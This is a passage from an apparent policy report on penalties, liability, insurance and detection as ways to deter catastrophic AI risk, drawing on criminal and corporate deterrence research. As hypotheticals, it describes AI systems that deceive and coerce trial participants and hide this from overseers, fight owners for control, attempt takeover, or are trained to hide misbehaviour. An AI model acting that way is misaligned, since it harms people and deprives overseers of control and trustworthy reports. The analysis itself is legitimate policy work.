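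| Change after the law | One strike | Two strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reoffending within two years | −9 | −14 |
| Chance that a new crime was violent | +4 | +9 |
| Chance that a new crime took place outside California | +6 | +8.5 |

Among people with two strikes who still offended, robbery became more common and burglary less common. Both are ways to take property, but robbery involves force, and the law punished the two almost equally. Murder became less common, which also fits the theory because a premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty. Those who left the state went mostly to Nevada and Arizona, where repeat offenders faced milder laws.

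Even on these estimates, the flat penalty reduced violent crime overall. Iyengar calculates that the law prevented 148,000 non-violent and 74,000 violent crimes a year, while the shift towards worse crimes added 21,000 violent ones, offsetting a little over a quarter of the fall in violent crime. The law also pushed about 50,000 crimes a year from California into other states.

The share of crimes that were violent could have risen without anyone switching to a worse crime if the law deterred burglars more easily than robbers. Iyengar acknowledges that she cannot fully separate the two explanations. As evidence of switching, she notes that a larger share of rapes occurred during burglaries and thefts after the law than before it.

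Roodman (2017) raises a more basic objection in *Deterrence Is De Minimis*, a review for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. He argues that Iyengar misread the law. She assumed that a burglary followed by a theft counted as two strikes, and a theft followed by a burglary as one. But according to Roodman, theft was not serious enough to count as a strike in either order, so both offenders had one strike and faced the same penalty. If he is right, her comparison cannot measure the law's effect, and both the fall in reoffending and the shift to violence lose most of their support.

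In *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, Marvell and Moody (2001) found that three-strikes laws were associated with 10 to 12 percent more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29 percent more in the long run. This pattern held in almost all of the 24 states with such laws. Marvell and Moody suggest that a few criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid a long sentence. Similarly, an AI developer might destroy evidence or silence employees once its penalty can't get any worse.

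The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. By 2000, California had sentenced more than 40,000 people under its law, but no other state had sentenced even 1,000. Laws that prosecutors hardly used seem unlikely to have raised homicides by a quarter, unless criminals greatly overestimated their chance of being sentenced under them. The result also conflicts with Iyengar's finding that murders fell.

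Economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had also been tried twice for strikeable offences but were convicted of a lesser offence in one of the trials. Those with two strikes were arrested about 15 percent less often after their release. Roodman reanalysed the data and found that the two-strike group had fewer arrests to begin with, 7.6 on average against 8.5. He also found that almost all of the apparent deterrence was in drug crimes, with essentially none in the violent and property crimes that make up the national crime rate.

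The law also raised the share of cases that went to a jury by almost 10 percent, according to Iyengar, perhaps because defendants who expected a very long sentence either way saw little point in pleading guilty. Someone arrested in Kern County was 13 times as likely as someone arrested in San Francisco to be sent to prison with a longer sentence under the law. In 1996, California's Supreme Court let judges disregard earlier strikes. Comparing people by the sentences they received therefore partly measures the choices of prosecutors and judges.

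### How American states grade their sentences

In most penalty systems, penalties rise much more steeply with the severity of the crime than they did in California. In *Marginal deterrence at work*, Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019) studied a survey of American prison inmates whose crimes dated from 1953 to 2003, and ranked the crimes on an official severity scale from 1 to 43. The average sentence for first-degree murder, at the top of the scale, was 30 times as long as for attempted trespassing, at the bottom. Sentences rose far more steeply in some states than in others, with the steepest rise in Oregon and the flattest in Minnesota.

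The study tests whether these differences follow the model by Mookherjee and Png described earlier. In that model, a state that can threaten a heavier maximum penalty or detect crime more cheaply should punish more heavily, especially for the worst crimes. Sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19 percent longer in states with the death penalty, or about 2.4 years longer for the average inmate. They were also about 8 percent longer where police wages, the study's measure of the cost of detection, were one standard deviation lower.

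The gap was widest for grave crimes. The death penalty made little difference to sentences for offences in the lower half of the scale. The top sentences were 32 times as long as the bottom ones in states with the death penalty, and 25 times as long in other states. Federal prisoners did not show this pattern, as one would expect, because federal guidelines set similar sentences everywhere.

These results describe how states choose penalties, and Crinò and colleagues do not claim that one feature of a state's system causes another. There is less evidence that grading penalties reduces serious crime. In the late 1990s, states with high crime rates punished grave crimes less severely than other states, and minor crimes more severely. A few years later they had reversed this, and violent crime had fallen faster there than elsewhere. But crime was falling everywhere, and unusually high crime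 rates often fall back towards the average whatever the laws are.

Dozens of legislatures grade penalties much as the theory recommends, which offers an AI regulator some reassurance. But the regulator should not assume that anyone has measured how many offenders graded penalties divert from worse crimes, and the condition for grading AI penalties depends on that number.

### Longer sentences and more certain ones

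Raising a penalty can reduce violations when people run a real risk of paying it. *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2004) found that red-light violations fell sharply when the fine for them rose in Israel and San Francisco. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights than others, but a higher fine reduced their violations by the same proportion. Younger drivers and those with older cars responded more, perhaps because they had less money.

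The evidence that longer prison sentences deter crime is weaker. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that more police reduce crime, but far less evidence that heavier punishments do. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that deterrence depends most on how likely people think they are to be punished.

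Britain's experience with drunk driving shows how that belief can change. A 1967 law made it a crime to drive with a blood alcohol level above a set limit. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped noticeably but soon began to rise again. The criminologist H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman describes, suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of getting caught, and that they gradually learned it was lower than they had thought. In 1970, the police gave one breath test for every 2 million miles driven.

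Other tests of severity gave similar results. Young people in Florida face adult courts, which punish more harshly, from their eighteenth birthday, but their arrest rate did not drop suddenly at that age. A study of about 500 American police districts found fewer armed robberies after states lengthened sentences for crimes involving guns. When Roodman doubled the population covered and used monthly figures, he could no longer distinguish this fall from a decline that had already begun.

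The main exception is Italy, which released about 22,000 prisoners in 2006. Any of them who committed another fairly serious crime within five years had to serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Each extra month left on the old sentence cut the chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, so an extra year cut it by about 2 points. Prisoners with more time left had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, which might explain some of the difference, but Roodman thinks deterrence was the main cause.

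In Italy, the threat was specific to each prisoner, who knew exactly how large it was. A regulator could do something similar by suspending part of a developer's fine and collecting it only if the developer commits another violation. This would probably deter more than a higher maximum fine in a statute that the developer's managers have never read.

Severity still has some use. *Getting Deterrence Right* (Cambridge Blog, 2025) points out that every punishment has some degree of both severity and certainty, and that extra severity may achieve little when certainty is low.

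### Inspecting and fining companies

Companies resemble AI developers more than burglars do, and some of the evidence on companies is better because regulators have inspected them at random. California's workplace safety agency runs random inspections in dangerous industries. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the agency had inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Their article, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, reports 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs at the inspected workplaces.

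Inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the environmental regulator agreed to double them at randomly selected factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that these factories complied only slightly more often. The regulator's main penalty was closing a factory, which it generally reserved for extreme polluters. In most of the extra inspections, the factory was over the pollution limit, but not by enough for the regulator to close it.

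Gujarat's regulator detected more violations and could impose a severe penalty, but it had no penalty suited to ordinary violations. A law that gave an AI regulator no option between dissolving a company and doing nothing could have the same weakness. Duflo and colleagues also estimate that inspections of factories chosen by officials reduced pollution about three times as much as inspections of factories chosen at random, because officials had a good idea of which factories were the dirtiest.

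Ordinary-sized fines can greatly reduce violations when companies see a regulator impose them. Shimshack and Ward's *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005) found that one additional fine against an American pulp or paper mill cut violations among mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

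That result is encouraging for AI, because so few companies train frontier models that all of them would notice if one were fined. But regulators may impose fines when they are also becoming stricter in other ways, which could explain part of the result. The mills also had to measure and report their own discharges, which made violations hard to hide, whereas a secret training run would not appear in any such report.

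Companies also respond to penalties that increase with repeated violations. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that fails to correct serious violations becomes a "high priority violator" and faces closer scrutiny and larger fines. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer used data on these plants to model when each would invest in cleaner equipment. They estimate that pollution damage would be 164 percent higher without escalation, if the overall level of fines stayed the same. This figure is simulated, because no regulator has abandoned escalation.

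Escalating penalties work for air pollution partly because a first violation does limited harm and leaves time to fix the plant. If the first violation is the release of a model that nobody can recall, a heavier fine for the second comes too late to prevent the harm.

### Cartels and companies that confess

Price fixing resembles secret AI development in that offenders hide it and insiders know most of the facts. In 1993, the US Justice Department promised not to prosecute the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began. Miller examined twenty years of cartel cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) and found that the number of cartels discovered rose soon after the change, then fell below its earlier level.

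Although undetected cartels cannot be counted, the rise and later fall in discoveries suggests that leniency both made detection easier and discouraged cartels. Discoveries should have stayed high if leniency had only made detection easier, and they should not have risen first if it had only discouraged cartels. However, the surviving cartels might instead have become better at hiding, which the same records could not show.

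Leniency is valuable only to those who would otherwise face a severe penalty, so the American result depends on fines and prison terms as well as on the offer of leniency. The effect of prison for managers is difficult to separate from the effect of fines on their companies. Scott Hammond, a former senior antitrust prosecutor, has said that his division found international cartels that stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison. Prosecutors have an interest in believing this, but the cartels he described were willing to risk fines in other countries.

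### Companies with little to lose

Companies that can avoid paying for the damage they cause do more of it, as the theory of judgment-proof offenders predicts. A 1998 US Supreme Court decision made it harder, in some parts of the country, to make parent companies pay for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel found in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) that the affected subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The subsidiaries did not produce more goods, but they seem to have spent less on controlling pollution.

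In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond, a financial guarantee that the state can draw on if a company fails to clean up its wells. About 6 percent of producers left the industry immediately, according to Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Most of those that left were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Groundwater pollution then fell sharply.

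Both changes affected how much of the penalty for pollution a company could avoid paying, but neither raised the nominal penalty. This supports the earlier suggestion that courts make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. The bond also removed the companies most likely to cause damage, which partly answers Shavell's worry that asset requirements shut out businesses that ought to operate. The Texas result applies only to AI disasters that a company could at least partly pay for.

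### Managers after industrial disasters

The largest penalties follow disasters, but they usually fall on companies rather than the people who ran them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal penalties. It later settled civil claims by American governments for about $20.8 billion. Prosecutors also charged the two BP supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but dropped those charges in 2015, and neither man went to prison.

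In the same month as the rig explosion, 29 miners died at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. A jury convicted Don Blankenship, chief executive of the mine's owner, of conspiring to violate safety standards, but acquitted him of the more serious charges. He received a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

These cases are too few and too different to measure deterrence, but they fit the earlier argument that courts hesitate to impose the heaviest penalties. They also depended on investigations of the wreckage to establish what had gone wrong. An AI regulator that acts before a disaster would have to persuade a jury without that evidence.

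The sums can also mislead because BP was one of the largest companies in the world and could survive payments that would have bankrupted most others. A smaller driller would have been judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full amount.

### Laws against weapons of mass destruction

The closest legal comparison to a ban on extinction-level AI is the law on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. American law allows life imprisonment for developing a biological weapon and requires at least 25 years for unlawfully making a nuclear one. It also allows the death penalty for using a chemical weapon if someone dies. British law allows life imprisonment for making biological or chemical weapons. Most of these penalties apply to the act itself, whether or not it causes harm.

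Very few people have faced such charges, and most were individuals with small amounts of poison. In one American case, Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The victim suffered a minor burn on her thumb, and Bond received a six-year sentence under the chemical weapons law. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2014, ruling that Congress had not meant the law to cover such an ordinary crime. Andreoni's model of reluctant courts would predict that judges narrow a severe law in this way when prosecutors apply it to a minor act.

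Serious cases could be rare because the penalties deter almost everyone, because almost nobody wants such weapons, or because people who want them cannot get the materials. Governments guard enriched uranium and restrict access to dangerous germs, and these controls alone might explain the shortage of cases. The cult Aum Shinrikyo manufactured sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, although Japan already had the death penalty for murder.

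Some violations also stay hidden for a long time. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Because no court could have punished the Soviet government, the case provides little evidence about penalties, but it shows that an absence of known violations does not prove compliance.

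A longer record would not settle the question for extinction. Fifty years without an event would not be surprising even if the event had a constant yearly probability of about 6 percent. The record also could not include a complete failure of deterrence, because nobody would have survived to record it.

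## Proposals for charging AI developers for catastrophic risk

Nobody could collect a fine after human extinction, so developers have to pay for that risk beforehand. Legal scholars and economists have proposed collecting the money through insurance premiums, or charging developers before each training run, after a smaller accident, or when an informant proves that someone has broken the law.

### Punitive damages for near misses

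Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to charge developers after accidents that could easily have been much worse. His example in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, the system deceives and coerces others into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug makes them ill and they sue. The developer probably thought the system was safe, but couldn't have been sure that any failure would be this limited.

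Ordinary damages compensate victims for the harm they suffered. Punitive damages come on top, and Weil would use them to charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked. His post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the amount each victim receives:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one victim.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages, including extinction.
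- CP is the victim's ordinary damages.
- CT is the total expected harm for which victims can collect damages.
- EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they cut the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

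Suppose the drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, and the system had a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. N is then $2 billion. Each victim suffered a hundredth of the harm, and their injuries are alike, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages.

EP and EA matter when the injuries differ. Suppose the system also made billing errors that cost another 100 people $100,000 each. Preventing the deception would reduce the risk of catastrophe proportionally, so its EP is 1, but preventing the billing errors would reduce it much less, so their EP is 0.2. The average, EA, is 0.6.

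| Victims | CP / CT | EP / EA | Punitive damages each | Total for 100 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived patients | 0.5% | 1.67 | $16.7 million | $1.67 billion |
| Overcharged customers | 0.5% | 0.33 | $3.3 million | $333 million |

The total is still $2 billion, but most of it now depends on the deception.

For a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, N is $82 billion if it counts everyone now alive, which only the largest developers could pay.

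These sums are also right only if a near miss is certain to happen first. If its probability is only 10 percent, a developer that would owe $2 billion after a near miss expects to pay $200 million. The award should then be $20 billion, which follows from the basic rule h/p when p is the chance of a near miss. The formula makes this correction if CT is the harm the developer should have expected at the start. A 10 percent chance of $10 million in harm makes CT $1 million instead of $10 million, so every award is ten times as large. But in the post, Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which leaves out the correction.

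Weil would also make developers strictly liable, meaning they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In a negligence case, by contrast, a court asks whether a driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. A court might similarly ask whether a developer skipped a standard precaution, but not whether the developer should have built the system at all.

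Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that broad strict liability would duplicate existing insurance and raise the total cost of insurance. The people this liability protects would be worse off if the extra safety were worth less than the extra cost. That could be true if the precautions prevented only minor injuries, but probably not if they also reduced a risk of extinction.

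### Objections to Weil's proposal

In the podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), interviewer Daniel Filan worries that a dangerous system may never have a small accident, because a very capable system would either behave well or do serious damage and get away with it. Weil replies that a system might reveal itself through a failed attempt to take control, or because it cares only about a narrow goal and doesn't mind getting caught. He adds that small accidents don't need to happen, as long as developers expect that they might. But he concedes that if developers can be confident they won't have near misses, governments will need other policies.

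Developers might also prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula reduces the incentive to do this, because halving the small harms leaves the total punitive damages unchanged unless N also falls. But preventing every small accident reduces the punitive damages to zero. In the clinical trial example, that would save the developer $2 billion even if the system remained just as dangerous. A catastrophe could become more likely if the developer prevented the accidents by training a system that hides its misbehavior better. Weil acknowledges the problem but sees no strong reason to think it likely.

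American courts would probably resist such large awards. They usually require proof of malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court suggested that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. Polinsky and Shavell argued long ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a defendant escapes liability, and Weil admits that courts did not follow their advice. He thinks state legislatures are more likely to make the change. Developers would also have advance notice under a statute, which might satisfy some of the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness.

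Estimating N may be the hardest part. Weil suggests that specialists list possible routes to catastrophe and estimate, for each route, the chance that the system was capable of it and the chance that it would have tried. If these chances are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the risk is one in 100,000 and the expected harm from extinction is $820 billion. If the developer's expert estimated each chance at a tenth of that, the expected harm would be $8.2 billion.

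Weil argues that juries don't need to be accurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. He also points out that regulators have to make similar estimates before they have seen how the system fails. But errors stop averaging out when some awards exceed what the developer owns. Suppose N is $1 trillion and juries are equally likely to award $100 billion or $1.9 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion then expects to pay only $550 billion.

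Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that such uncertain awards would lead developers to take much more care, and suggests that they may find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. He is probably right, given that the two experts in the example above differ by more than $800 billion.

### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a more mechanical version in his blog post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that it escapes control before its owners act. Hanson expects many near misses for every such disaster, and would make the owners strictly liable for the harm. The damages would be:

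D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1. The exponent n is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI system: it improves itself, acts as an agent, handles a wide range of tasks, deceives people intentionally, undergoes a major change in values, fights its owners for control, or steals from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

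Suppose the clinical trial does $10 million of harm, M is $1 million, and three of the signs contributed. The damages are $88 million if F is 2 and $11 billion if F is 10. If all eight signs contributed, the damages are $2.8 billion if F is 2 and $1.1 quadrillion if F is 10. The result therefore depends mostly on F, and the formula does not connect F to the probability of extinction.

Hanson told Weil that he wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would, because many of the signs are matters of degree, and he sees no good reason to give them equal weight. But he would welcome a formula that was easy to apply and followed the actual risk more closely.

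Hanson's scheme, like Weil's, collects nothing for a risk of extinction unless a smaller accident happens first. Hanson would also require owners to carry liability insurance, because the harm could exceed their assets.

### Compulsory insurance

A developer pays insurance premiums whether or not an accident happens. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous abilities, and a developer could not release a model until it had insurance or enough capital of its own. An insurer might insist on precautions even if the developer's managers didn't believe in the danger. But a developer that would owe nothing after a disaster has little to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance is unlikely to work without liability.

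Insurers may be unable to set a sensible price for catastrophic AI risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses occur at random, the largest possible loss has a limit, and customers can afford the premium. Catastrophic AI risk could meet none of these three. Insurers also have almost no past losses or court cases to learn from.

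Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asked insurers what they might offer. They might cover a developer for a few hundred million dollars, at an annual premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical insurance against cyberattacks. Trout expects that few insurers, if any, would offer much more than $500 million of cover for an AI catastrophe. Weil believes that no existing policy of any kind covers more than about $10 billion, which would pay for 1,000 deaths at $10 million each.

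Trout recommends requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. He would bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to demand extra precautions. Since ordinary insurers might refuse to sell this cover, he would encourage developers to form a mutual (a non-profit insurer owned by its customers) like the one American nuclear operators have. If they failed to do so, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

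*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also favors a mutual and considers catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens. The market for such bonds would be limited because developers know much more about the risk than investors do.

Even a willing insurer would leave the risk of extinction out of its premium, because it would never have to pay that claim. A $2 billion policy would cost the same for a model that added no risk of extinction as for one that added a one-in-a-thousand risk, if both were equally likely to cause smaller disasters. A premium of 10 percent of coverage would be $200 million a year, compared with an expected harm of $82 trillion from the riskier model. The premium would reflect the risk of extinction only if near misses led to large punitive damages, or if the same faults caused both small and large disasters.

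Weil and Trout disagree about whether to copy American nuclear law, which since 1957 has limited the liability of nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the limit. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, considers the law a successful precedent. Weil objects that regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, so developers should bear the full risk. Trout replies that a high enough limit does little harm, because beyond a certain level of damage, greater liability hardly changes how careful a company is.

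### Shared liability

Ben Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes making competitors pay when the developer responsible for a catastrophe cannot. Each competitor's share would depend on how risky it was, calculated from measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes $3 trillion of damage. It loses everything, and the other developers owe the remaining $2 trillion. A developer responsible for 30 percent of that owes $600 billion. If it could reduce the chance of this disaster by one percentage point, it would save $6 billion on average. It therefore has a strong reason to share safety tools with its competitor or press for an outside audit.

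Friedman considers whether developers would take more risks if others had to share the cost. His simplest answer is to have others contribute only after the responsible developer has paid everything it has. He would allow exceptions, because bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or pass the developer's technology to a more reckless owner.

This scheme does not increase the losses of the developer that causes a disaster, so any extra care has to come from pressure by its competitors. Developers can observe one another better than most regulators can, but they may not discover a secret training run. The scheme also collects nothing before a disaster, so it would reduce extinction risk only through precautions that developers took against disasters they expected to survive.

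### Charging developers in advance

A more demanding proposal, known as apocalypse insurance, would make a developer pay everyone it endangers before it takes the risk. This is more like buying permission than buying insurance. At the value of life used earlier, a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone would cost the developer $82 billion.

Some people would refuse any price, and the developer cannot endanger only those who agree, so a government would have to set the payment. As an earlier section showed, there may be no acceptable price for a risk greater than about 1 in 180. The developer would also have to pay in cash, because a promise to share future profits would be worth something only if the gamble succeeded.

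Trout's 2024 article on uninsurable risks contains the most detailed plan of this kind. Developers that train models above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probability of each disaster in a regular survey.

The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate, predicts the others' answers, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. If 20 percent of experts say the risk exceeds one in 1,000, but the group predicted that only 10 percent would, those experts earn a reward. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's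 own answers when calculating its fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research through quadratic financing, which favors projects with many contributors. The government would add nothing to a project that received $4 million from one developer, but would add $12 million to a project that received $1 million from each of four developers.

This plan charges developers for a risk of extinction even if no accident ever happens. Weil objects to taxing AI because two models of the same size can carry very different risks, whereas every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage. A fee based only on computing power would therefore be no lower for a developer that took more care. Setting fees for individual developers would help only if the experts could tell which models were safer.

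A developer could also avoid the fee by training in secret. The state would still need inspectors and a penalty for unpaid fees, so it would face the same difficulties with fines and detection.

### Fine-insured bounties

Hanson also devised a system of private law enforcement by informants, called fine-insured bounties. Everyone must carry insurance that guarantees any fine they might owe. Anyone who proves a violation collects the fine as a bounty, and the insurer pays if the offender cannot. Insurers therefore have a reason to watch their customers and charge more for suspicious behavior, such as buying large numbers of AI chips.

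The website Extinction Bounties proposes using this system against dangerous AI research. According to the site, a fine of about $1 million per person, which the state could impose again every day, would be enough to deter researchers. A researcher who earns $10 million a year makes about $40,000 per working day, so the fine deters them if the chance of having to pay it for a given day's work is above 4 percent. If a colleague has a 20 percent chance of eventually exposing the project and proving everything the researcher did, the expected fine is $200,000 a day.

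After a year, the fines could reach $250 million, far more than most researchers own. An insurer that knew about the work would charge at least $50 million to cover it, so the researcher would have to pay long before any disaster. But a company that expected to gain $3 trillion could afford such premiums for 1,000 researchers, at a total cost of $50 billion. The law would have to stop companies from paying their researchers' premiums, or fine the companies as well.

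Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* admits that informants might take bribes. If a secret project would bring a $50 million fine and the informant would receive $10 million of it, the laboratory could offer $15 million for silence, and both would be better off. Giving the informant the whole fine would leave little room for such a deal, but it would make false accusations more tempting.

Informants receive nothing unless a court convicts, which discourages baseless claims, but a large bounty may still make them worth the gamble. If an innocent developer has a 1 percent chance of conviction, accusing it is worth $100,000 on average when the bounty is $10 million and $500,000 when the bounty is $50 million. Someone who had to spend $200,000 on a case would bring it only for the larger bounty. Making unsuccessful accusers pay the developer's costs would help, but might also discourage honest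 informants.

Huge fines under a vague law might also deter researchers from useful work, which Extinction Bounties acknowledges could include AI safety research. For example, an engineer who builds a deceptive model to study deception might not know whether a court would consider it a violation. The site suggests that careful legal drafting could solve these problems, but insurers might refuse to cover any advanced AI research long before a court settled the limits.

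### How detection affects the AI race

Paying inspectors only when they catch someone can also weaken detection, according to *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), an early attempt to connect detection rates to competition between AI companies. In its model, the first company to build a new AI system wins a large prize. Skipping precautions makes a company faster by a factor s but brings a probability r of a disaster that destroys the prize. Ignoring the small cost of precautions, two companies do better overall if both are careful when:

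(1 − r)s < 1

But companies that imitate their most successful competitors become careful only when (1 − r)s is below one-third. If reckless companies are 1.5 times as fast, caution is better for the companies as a group once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent, but they don't adopt it until the risk reaches 78 percent. Regulation is useful when the risk is between these two levels.

The government in the model relies on private regulators. A good regulator catches 60 percent of reckless companies and a poor one catches none, but good inspections cost 1 unit more. When a regulator catches a reckless company, it usually slows the company to half the speed of a careful one. Companies can see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be careful.

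Suppose the government pays 1.2 units for each reckless company caught. Companies learn to behave whenever they have a good regulator, which then catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent on good inspections. Regulators stop paying for these inspections, and the companies become reckless again. The paper therefore recommends "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back from any regulator that misses a violation. If companies behave only under a good regulator, a good regulator makes 0.2 units and a poor one makes nothing.

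In this model, a detection rate of about 60 percent works best, because a higher rate also stops companies from taking risks that benefit society, which the paper calls overregulation. If the government inspected companies itself at the same rate, it would prevent all the recklessness between the two levels but cause much more overregulation elsewhere. Private regulators cause less overregulation because they stop investing where inspections would not deter anyone.

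The warning about overregulation doesn't apply to extinction. The basic model assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it, so if reckless companies are four times as fast, recklessness is preferable until the risk of disaster reaches 75 percent. Bova and colleagues find that once the harm to other people is large enough, for example 20 percent of the benefit of having the technology sooner, overregulation matters much less and higher detection rates are justified. Vigilant incentives also require the government to find out what a regulator missed, and it may be too late to do this after a catastrophe.

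Connecticut's new AI law creates a pilot program for private regulators, in which the state may approve up to five organizations to certify AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers typically choose and pay their own certifiers under such schemes, which gives the certifiers a financial reason to be lenient.

Later models include other influences on developers. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) finds that regulators need incentives to regulate well, which could come from government rewards or from users who trust AI only when regulation is effective. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) adds journalists who investigate developers and inform users. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and developers interact repeatedly, and stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long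 run. These models rely partly on users refusing unsafe products, which is a weak defense against extinction because a user gets all the benefit of a useful product but bears only a tiny part of the risk.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models tests for dangerous abilities and relates the chance of detecting such an ability to the level of danger that the tests look for. It leaves out the harm the ability could do, so it could help estimate p but cannot be used to set a fine.

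Economists do not yet seem to have published a model of AI developers that combines limited liability, imperfect detection and a risk of extinction. Trout's work on insurance comes closest. It explains how limited liability, competition and overconfidence can each make developers careless, but it does not calculate the best penalty or detection rate.

### What experts expect to work

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied a wider range of policies in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. In January and February 2025, they asked 24 US-based specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 types of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which participants typically see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

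The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they had become more doubtful about the feasibility of most of them. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising. They thought mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI were the least promising.

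Much of this pessimism was about politics. The experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years, so they saw more promise in steps that states, companies and non-profit organizations could take without it. A measure with a low rating might therefore still deter developers if a government adopted it. Voluntary standards may be easy to introduce, but they would impose little penalty on a developer that expects to gain billions by ignoring them.

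## The penalties in AI laws and bills

Legislators have mostly required disclosure, which the RAND experts thought was among the most promising approaches. American states can fine a developer for hiding a risk or breaking its own safety promises, but not for creating the risk. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risk. Two bills in Congress would go further, and one of them includes long prison sentences.

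### What each law punishes

The AI Act applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, national authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that the Act bans, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. The limit is €15 million or 3 percent for most other violations, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for misleading the authorities.

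Frontier models come under separate rules for general-purpose models, which require companies that develop the most advanced ones to assess and reduce large-scale risks. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine these companies up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they break the rules intentionally or through negligence. The same limit applies to a developer that withholds information or refuses access to its model.

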